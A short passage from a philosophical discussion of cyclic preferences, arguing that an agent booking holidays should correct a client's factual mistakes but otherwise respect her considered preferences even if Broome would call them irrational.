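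Her reasons matter even when the cycle is clearly stable, because she may be making the same choices each time out of a mistaken belief rather than a considered preference. She may prefer the city to the Alps because she thinks the Alpine hotel has no restaurant. If it has one, the agent should tell her and ask again. Her reason may also depend on turning something down herself, as Maurice's does, and may no longer apply if the agent makes the booking without offering her the alternative. But if she understands all three holidays and can explain each preference, the agent has no mistake to correct, even if Broome would call her preferences irrational.
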